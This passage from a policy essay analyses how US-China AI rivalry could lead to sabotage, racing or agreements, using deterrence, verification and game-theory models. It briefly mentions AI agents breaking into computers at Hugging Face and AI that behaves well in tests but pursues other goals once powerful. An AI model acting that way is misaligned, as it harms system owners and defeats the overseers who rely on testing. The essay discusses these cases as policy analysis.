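The critics' arguments weaken different premises: small leads and surviving nuclear forces weaken the first, while vague red lines, fear of retaliation and the strangeness of attacking a civilian business weaken the second. Hardened or scattered data centres weaken the third, because the United States might continue development despite the attacks.

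But the last premise matters more than the multiplication suggests. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Doubt about whether Washington would back down therefore weakens the argument both directly and by making a Chinese attack less likely. Delaney thinks the United States would find it easier to accept limits if China accepted them too, but would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own. The three-premise argument, like the arithmetic, therefore depends on whether the restraint is mutual.

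Most of the 25% covers a world in which sabotage has actually happened, because Delaney's second premise counts only attacks that set American AI back by six months or more. The figure hardly includes peaceful deterrence, in which the United States holds back because it foresees an attack. Delaney does consider that possibility, and observes that a government expecting to lose such a contest might do best not to race, or at least not visibly. If it raced in secret, however, that would make MAIM unstable.

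### The debate in 2026

Some of the critics have made their own proposals. Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI and to become better at withstanding attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. Two of the three RAND critics therefore favour hardening, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider provocative. Whether sabotage would work is still unsettled, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues referred readers to Hendrycks, Abecassis and the RAND group for different views.

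No government is known to have adopted MAIM. The stated American policy is to win the AI race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the administration, compares its record with Schmidt's warning that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures for winning the race, and in November an executive order compared the urgency of the country's task to that of the Manhattan Project. The Center for AI Safety has published a supporter's appeal to policymakers to implement *Superintelligence Strategy*.

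Jacob Stokes has called for the Pentagon to study strikes on Chinese data centres, which comes closest to MAIM. But his aim is to stop China from getting ahead, and he does not suggest that America should leave its own projects open to attack. Trump and Xi have spoken of "joint guardrails" but have not published any red line that either would enforce. In 2026, Mazarr found that neither side seemed to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese official opinion described a gradual contest.

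In April 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage, apart from export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Their absence is harder to explain now, because automated AI research looks much closer and still no government has publicly threatened to disable it. This is some evidence against the prediction that states will turn to sabotage by default. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that spies and military hackers need little prompting to prepare and that outsiders would not see the preparations, but sabotage cannot deter a state that has never heard the threat.

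## Reassurance, resilience and agreement as ways to remove the motive to attack

A government can also try to give its rival less reason to attack without threatening the rival's AI. In the model of preventive war, a declining state weighs what it could lose by waiting, what an attack would achieve and how likely the shift in power is. Reassurance lowers the loss the state expects, resilience reduces what an attack could achieve, and an agreement to limit AI makes the shift less likely.

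### Reassurance

Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst thing a dominant state could do to a rival, which is to threaten its survival as a country. They examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not trample them even if AI made it easy. They think such reassurance would serve American interests, because a war with a near-equal would badly harm the United States even if it won.

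In the earlier numerical example, leaders who feared subjugation preferred even a very destructive war to peace. If they came to believe that peace would mean losing only what was in dispute, they would no longer fight such a war, but they would still fight one in which they expected to suffer little. A promise not to subjugate China covers only its survival, so China could fully believe it and still expect to give way on Taiwan. Reassurance is therefore better suited to preventing a desperate war than to preventing a cyberattack from which the attacker expects little harm to itself.

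Getting a rival to believe the promise is a commitment problem, and AI makes it worse in two ways. In what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, the promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when penalties that would hurt it today may be trivial. In the type-shift problem, the government's intentions change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

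#### Costly signals

An aggressive government can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one, so a promise alone is weak evidence of its intentions. A costly signal is an action whose cost reveals something about a government's intentions or changes its incentives. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

*Tying hands* means setting up a penalty for breaking a promise later. For example, a president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that going back on it would mean losing face. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments would have little power to punish a state that already dominated them.

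*Sunk costs* are costs a state pays now, whatever it does later, such as the expense of mobilising troops. *Instalment costs* come later but are equally unavoidable, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Neither changes what a state will want to do once it is dominant. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either of them 20. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one up to 120. The aggressive government can therefore match any payment the restrained one would make, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

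*Reducible costs* are costs a state bears now and can recover later by behaving as it promised. The United States could hand valuable assets to a third party, which would keep them if the United States trampled a rival. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 100 to restrain an aggressive government. A restrained government could accept that because it would expect to keep its claim on the assets. The rival still would not know which kind of government it faced, but this would matter less because the deposit would restrain even an aggressive one.

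Patell and Guest suggest putting AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A deposit of chips large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and its value might look small once AI had made the United States much richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

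#### Making trampling impossible

A *foreclosure guarantee* is stronger than a costly signal because it removes the United States' option of trampling its rivals. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed to do so, or that refused to use them even when its operators asked. If rivals were sure of this guarantee, they would not need to trust American intentions.

Nobody can yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Even an AI with no obvious military abilities could help with general research that led to new weapons, and an AI that kept its promises could help build a successor that did not. Developers might try to make each generation of AI pass its promises on to the next, but this would mean building AI whose goals people could not later change, which would reduce the danger of war but make people more likely to lose control of AI.

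Weapons could also be built with limits, such as an "active shield" that can fire only after it detects an attack. Active shields would reassure others only if they made up most of the American arsenal and were hard to fool. In negotiations over what counts as an attack, each government would have a reason to propose a test that it secretly knew how to trick.

More modest steps are available now. American companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could tighten its control over the use of force and over secret weapons programmes. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations lasting more than a week, but such a rule might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no troops and end within hours. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire if other countries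 took them as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

#### Why a rival's doubts help

Patell and Guest's model shows how much risk a rival would tolerate. Suppose the United States is certain to become dominant and currently intends restraint, but may turn aggressive with probability p. If war would cost the rival c and being trampled would cost it V, it holds back only while

p ≤ c / V

With c = 20 and V = 100, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of a change of heart above 20%. Few governments could assure a rival that their successors are that unlikely to turn aggressive. But if the rival thinks the United States has only a 50% chance of becoming dominant, it can tolerate a 40% chance that a dominant United States would turn aggressive. If it puts the chance of American dominance below 20%, it would not attack even if it were certain that a dominant United States would turn aggressive.

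The promise also need not last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to feel safe only until then. Reassurance is most useful early, while leaders still doubt that anyone will gain a decisive advantage, because it gets harder as evidence of a large lead builds up. If a government waits for a crisis before offering it, it will probably be too late.

### Resilience

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Resilience makes an attack less worthwhile. Suppose again that the United States leads China by six months. A Chinese attack that caused a nine-month delay would put China three months ahead. But if backups and spare sites cut the delay to two months, the United States would still be four months ahead, and China would have risked a war to narrow the gap by only two months.

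Frelinger and Mueller build their AGI Rideout strategy on this idea. They draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government whose forces could ride out a first strike did not have to launch them at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be harder to disrupt and the armed forces to develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

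In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview about the strategy, Mueller criticises the belief that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some AGI threshold, because it distracts from keeping the race stable. Frelinger adds that governments become unpredictable when they act on expectations about the future, including fears they have created themselves.

Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. It would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape it. Mazarr extends resilience to the whole of society, from power grids to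 disaster recovery, because he expects AI to produce a growing series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists making a pathogen, which bombing a rival's data centres would not address.

American resilience addresses only part of the motive for war. China would have less to fear if its own nuclear forces and infrastructure could withstand whatever American AI made possible, but protecting American data centres does not give China that resilience. It could even hasten an attack, since a government might act before the work was finished if it saw its chance to disable a rival's AI disappearing. Mazarr's plan is better on this point because he wants both countries to feel confident that neither can suddenly impose its will.

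#### If one side gets a fast and lasting lead

Mazarr's case depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He concedes that a single sharp threshold could change his assessment, because leaders would then face the possibility of strategic defeat. A lagging state would have to prepare defences against weapons that nobody had yet designed. Its own generals would see a promise not to attack as accepting defeat, and the leading state's promise not to exploit its advantage would face the power-shift problem.

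That objection has grown stronger since Mazarr wrote in February 2026, because automated AI research now looks closer. Manufacturing is slow, so defenders would still have some time, though not much against cyberweapons. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not depend on gradual progress in the way Mazarr's does, but its defences would have to be ready before the weapons they are meant to stop.

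### Agreement to limit AI

If both countries gave up the most dangerous kinds of AI development, such as fully automated research, neither would have to trust the other with overwhelming power. Even rivals might find this worthwhile. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, they end up sabotaging each other although both would do better by cooperating. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up and threaten both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

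A shared danger does not stop all cheating on an AI agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it can comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that expects to suffer from any disaster it causes has some reason not to cheat, but only the prospect of detection and punishment will deter a state that mainly wants to be first.

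Punishment also deters less as AGI gets closer. Suppose cheating immediately gains a state 10 points, its rival has an even chance of noticing, and punishment would take away 4 points for each year left before AGI. The expected loss is 2 points a year, so it outweighs the gain only if AGI is more than five years away. The RAND researchers therefore want states to prepare penalties or rewards that would apply after AGI arrives. That would help, but a state that had won a decisive advantage might ignore them.

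#### What inspectors would have to check

Patell and Guest divide verification into two claims. A state has to show that the AI systems its rival knows about comply with the rules, and that it has no powerful systems its rival doesn't know about.

Inspectors checking known systems would have to learn enough about a model to judge it without learning how to build one. A single inspection would not be enough, because anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Ruling out secret systems is even harder, because inspectors would have to prove that something does not exist. They might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Special hardware in AI chips could enforce some limits automatically, but its designers have said it might take several years to develop.

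The RAND researchers conclude that verification has to start with domestic oversight. A government that doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing can't prove to another government that they are complying. Registers of computing power, licences, audits and compulsory incident reports would therefore help with arms control as well as ordinary regulation. The researchers also recommend ways of checking computers without exposing trade secrets, and suggest that a state might help its rival build oversight systems, because an agreement can only go as far as the more reluctant side allows.

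Some of this conflicts with resilience. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and scatter parts of its AI infrastructure, but hidden sites would make it harder to convince China that there were no secret projects. A government may have to choose which strategy to favour before it knows how fast AI will advance. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) examines seven broad strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unresolved assumptions. He warns that committing to one too early or too late would close off others.

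#### Why a treaty is unlikely

Agreeing to limit AI is difficult because the leading country does not want to give up its lead and the country behind does not want to make its disadvantage permanent. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, May 2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said in the same article that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI.

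After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, although Chinese models have recently trailed by only months.

All this makes a treaty limiting AI development unlikely in the near future, but it is weaker evidence about what governments would do after a serious scare. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration showed little interest in talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Within weeks, officials were discussing an emergency channel.

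### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments had tried before. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as largely theoretical and turned to export controls. That November in Peru, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, but it addressed one of the most direct ways AI could start a nuclear war.

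The September 2026 summit in Washington produced written commitments from the US and China to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese wrote "artificial intelligence". An agreement about "super intelligence incidents" therefore does not mean that either side accepts any limit on superintelligence in the usual sense.

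Neither quoted passage defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

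A working channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It would do little to stop a preventive attack, because a state planning one fears what its rival will be able to do later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI, but close enough to believe it can catch up.

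Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said more than they put in writing. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", without explaining them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

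*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese government's summary included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The White House had not published its own when the article appeared.

| Commitment | In writing | Only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September) | Statements by both governments | – |
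| Greater cooperation on AI (November) | China's summary of the meeting | – |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | – | Bessent, on television |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | – | Trump, without details |

The Shenzhen meeting also illustrates the type-shift problem. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump had about two years left in office, and his party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. A Chinese official judging American intentions could reasonably give the new rules more weight than Trump's friendly words.

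### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He relied partly on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

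Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The press release from 10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

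So far the compact is a written British proposal, and no other government has announced that it will sign. The four aims set no limit on computing power or automated research. The checks they describe apply to companies and would not let the United States or China inspect the other's projects. But incident reports and independent checks are the kind of domestic oversight that the RAND researchers think must come before any verifiable limits. If the United States and China both adopted them, the two governments would have reports to send through the incident channel, and inspectors could build on the domestic checks.

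American support for Burnham's plan is doubtful. Trump claimed in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article also reports that the American counterpart to Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets.

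The timing is another difficulty. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit before acting, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

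## How rivalry raises the AI risk that governments will accept

Until rivals agree on limits, each government must decide how much danger it will accept to stay ahead. Hostility raises that amount, even if everyone fears losing control of AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of rival companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each company may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Governments can reason the same way, and they also have to worry about their rivals' armies.

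### Why speed costs safety

Safety work takes time, computing power and skilled people, and a race leaves less of each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubled the pace of AI development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it. Competition would also draw people and computers away from safety work and into making AI more powerful.

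Much safety research consists of testing AI for dangerous behaviour. The tests can show that a system is about to become more capable than its developers know how to handle, but this warning is of little use to a government that won't stop development because it fears a rival.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most about alignment from the most advanced systems, and that those systems can do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. This is a serious argument about technical problems, but better AI would do much less to speed up legislation, treaties or public debate. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

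Governments have made similar trade-offs with older weapons. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

### The break-even risk

A simple calculation shows how hostility affects the trade. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1 to a state, a rival's victory costs it E, and an AI catastrophe costs it K. If the state develops AI carefully, it wins with probability p and there is no risk of catastrophe. Racing raises its chance of winning to p + D but adds a risk r of catastrophe. Careful development is worth

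p − (1 − p)E

and racing is worth

(1 − r)[(p + D) − (1 − p − D)E] − rK

These are equal when

r = D(1 + E) / [(p + D) − (1 − p − D)E + K]

The state will race if the added risk is below this figure. The top of the fraction is what racing gains if nothing goes wrong, which is an extra chance D of turning a defeat into a victory. The bottom is the loss from a catastrophe, measured against the result the state could otherwise expect from racing. With p = 0.5 and D = 0.2, the highest acceptable risks are:

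| Cost of a rival's victory (E) | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifference) | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 (wartime enmity) | 13% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 29% | 2.3% |

If the harm from catastrophe is set at 10, a state that is indifferent to its rival's victory will accept a risk of 1.9%. A state with wartime enmity will accept 13%, even though it considers catastrophe twice as bad as defeat, because it fears catastrophe as much as the indifferent state does but fears defeat more. If it considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, the formula reduces to D/(p + D), which is 29% here regardless of how bad the two outcomes are.

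The value a government puts on K matters as much as its hostility. If its leaders think mainly about their own country's survival, they may see little difference between human extinction and foreign conquest. If they also count the deaths of everyone else and the loss of future generations, K should be far larger than E, and the acceptable risk should be very small.

The example's largest omission is the rival's response. Suppose E is 5, K is 10, and each state that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 20%. If the rival holds back, racing is worth −1.7 to a state and holding back is worth −2. If the rival races, racing is worth −3.6 and holding back is worth −3.9. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

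The example also leaves out any danger that exists without the race. If a rival is likely to build AI carelessly anyway, a state gains less safety by holding back, so it may accept more risk of its own. But racing could also provoke a preventive attack, which would make racing less attractive. The example also assumes that leaders know r. Experts disagree widely about it, and leaders who want to race have a motive to believe the lower estimates.

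### Enmity, the number of competitors and information

In the break-even example, a state either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams that each choose how many precautions to take. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so taking more precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

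A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know about skill. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by e. At that level, the second team would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk of trying to overtake. If each team knows only its own skill, the less skilled teams take the most risk.

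When µ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No one's skill known | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
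| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, and in this case so does having fewer teams. The risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then helps less. When two teams at full enmity know their own and each other's skill, raising µ from 1 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 23%. Technology largely determines µ, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

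The model assumes that somebody will build the AI and that an AI built with no precautions would certainly cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. A government that expected defeat to mean its destruction might feel that way, particularly in a war.

The finding that ignorance is safest seems to count against Sarah Kreps's argument that a more transparent race could be more stable. However, in a later model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the race is safer overall if abilities are public than if each state knows only its own, unless a small lead in performance is almost enough to decide the winner. States that can see each other's abilities may find that they are far apart and compete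 less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win.

That exception could apply to AI. If the first state to automate AI research could quickly get far ahead of the others, even a small lead would matter a great deal. Secrecy would still have its own dangers, because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much emphasis on speed.

### The state that is slightly behind

Stafford and colleagues model a race in which two states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, using it is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

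It is hard for rival states to keep waiting until they have fully mastered the technology. In one numerical example, cautious use of an early version carries a 1% risk of disaster. If that version also has a one-in-eight chance of ending the race, both states will wait for full mastery only if losing the race is at most 16% as bad as a disaster.

The most dangerous competitor in this model can be a state that is behind but still has a chance. A state far behind gives up, and a state level with its rival can compete using AI it understands fairly well. A state that is only somewhat behind may be able to win only by deploying AI it barely understands, and it will do so if enmity is high enough. The leader may then take more risk as well, to finish before the trailing state causes a disaster.

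People show a similar tendency in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A simplified game can't show how strong this tendency would be in a government, but the result suggests that a country could become more reckless as it fell behind, even if its leaders weren't unusually willing to take risks.

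China could fit this description if its leaders decided they could not accept second place, although its shortage of chips limits what a gamble could achieve. The United States could make a gamble more likely by treating China as an enemy while leaving it close enough to hope of taking the lead.

Making a technology safer can also increase the total danger, because states become more willing to use it. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version of the technology before mastering it if the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20%. If safety research cuts that risk to just under 17%, both states use it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger. It is therefore risky to release partly solved safety methods into a race on the assumption that nobody will change their behaviour.

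Outsiders could reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against adopting either approach as a general policy. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider another possibility, a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue the dangerous technology. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the pact without outside enforcement. But if the rewards for coming first are high, whether it works depends on how far behind the laggard is.

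### When both sides race, and when both can hold back

RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each of two countries a choice between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Developing AGI first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

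(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the numerator of the break-even fraction in different symbols. A − B, the difference between winning and losing, corresponds to 1 + E, and 0.5 − x, the chance of winning that a country gives up by not matching its rival, corresponds to D. If D = 0.2 and E = 5, a country will accelerate unless it expects the shared cost to exceed 1.2.

Below that level, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although each would prefer that neither did. Above it, they are in a coordination game, in which each is willing to keep to the baseline if it expects the other to do so, but will accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make restraint possible, but does not guarantee it.

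Acceleration remains possible however great the potential harm, because the model assumes that one reckless country creates all the danger and a second adds none. If the second country's acceleration added enough danger, that country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes to the model that could alter the result.

In a version with many rounds, each round may produce AGI, and until one does, both countries gain something from ordinary AI. Suppose the advantage of racing exceeds its harm to both countries by 10 when AGI arrives, but in every round without AGI a country gains 2 less by racing alone than it would under mutual restraint. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, restraint can last only if the chance of AGI in each round is below about 17%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets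 closer, and the punishments that could enforce an agreement become weaker too. But fewer people see a need for restraint when AGI seems distant.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated interaction makes cooperation easier if restraint benefits the rivals enough in the meantime. In Root's models, it makes the rivalry worse, and the chance to cooperate comes from shared dangers that build up. Repeated interaction alone is therefore not enough reason to expect rivals to learn to cooperate.

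### Selfish reasons to take care

A state that causes a global catastrophe suffers from it too, so each side has a selfish reason to be careful, but the danger has to be large and visible enough to outweigh the prize. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can each change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research.

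If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, only restraint can last. Faster safety research and more patience also favour restraint. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, mutual racing remains possible when the danger is low enough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms accept considerable risk because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at 40% of racing speed. Even acting together, the firms would rather race than keep pace with safety research unless racing carried the equivalent of more than about a 6% chance of disaster a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms counted the harm to everyone else. They think their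 results might also apply to the United States and China. A government has more reason than a company to count its own citizens' deaths, but it may ignore deaths abroad.

Restraint is also harder if developers can hide what they have built. The longer a firm can keep new AI secret, the larger the lead it can gain before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. This is another argument for transparency about the systems companies use internally as well as those they sell.

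Better relations between rivals would not remove every incentive to develop AI too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three parts of this incentive: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. A truce with China would mainly reduce the contest, so an American company could still risk everyone else's lives for profit.

#### Spending a lead on safety

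A state with a secure lead can be more careful, which is one argument for winning the race early. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument, but it also shows that hostility removes much of the safety that a lead allows. When everyone's skill is known, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 60% if enmity is 0.5, but only 30% at full enmity.

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, which fits this reasoning, but whoever is ahead still has to choose caution. The people Qian asked in Washington had no clear idea how large a lead would be enough, so the United States may never decide that it is far enough ahead to slow down for safety.

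#### Unreliable AI as a weapon

Governments also want weapons that work, so even a ruthless one has a reason to test for AI that ignores orders or attacks its own side. Abraham and colleagues add that small accidents could cause a public backlash and slow the country that had hurried. Racing would then bring less benefit than its supporters expect, and might even reduce a country's chance of coming first.

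The military's need for obedient AI protects mostly against faults that show up early. An AI that behaves well in tests but pursues different goals once it has real power would look like an excellent weapon until it was too late. Stafford and colleagues also find that competition encourages states to take risks even when an accident would harm only the state that caused it. Military usefulness is therefore a reason to make AI obedient in situations that an army can test, but it doesn't guarantee control of a superintelligence.

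### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence also show that racing would defeat its own purpose. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

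One danger is war, since a rival that shared these beliefs about superintelligence would have a reason to launch a preventive attack. A state could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have much less need to race them. It could try to keep its project secret, but that would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could still win the race, but in a race that close, nobody would have time to spare for safety.

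The belief in a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more harmful and more likely. An AI able to defeat every army could defeat the army of the state that built it. To give one state such an advantage, AI would probably have to improve so fast that others could not catch up or intervene. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next, with little time to find new ones.

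Even an AI that stayed under control could endanger the country that built it. If the AI gave a decisive advantage over foreign armies, whichever company, official or agency controlled it would also have an advantage over domestic opponents. The United States might race to protect democracy from China and, in doing so, give a few Americans the power to overrule their own institutions. Secrecy and haste would make it harder to set up safeguards beforehand.

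Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would race if the other raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses the older name, a stag hunt. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. On these numbers, even far from perfect inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

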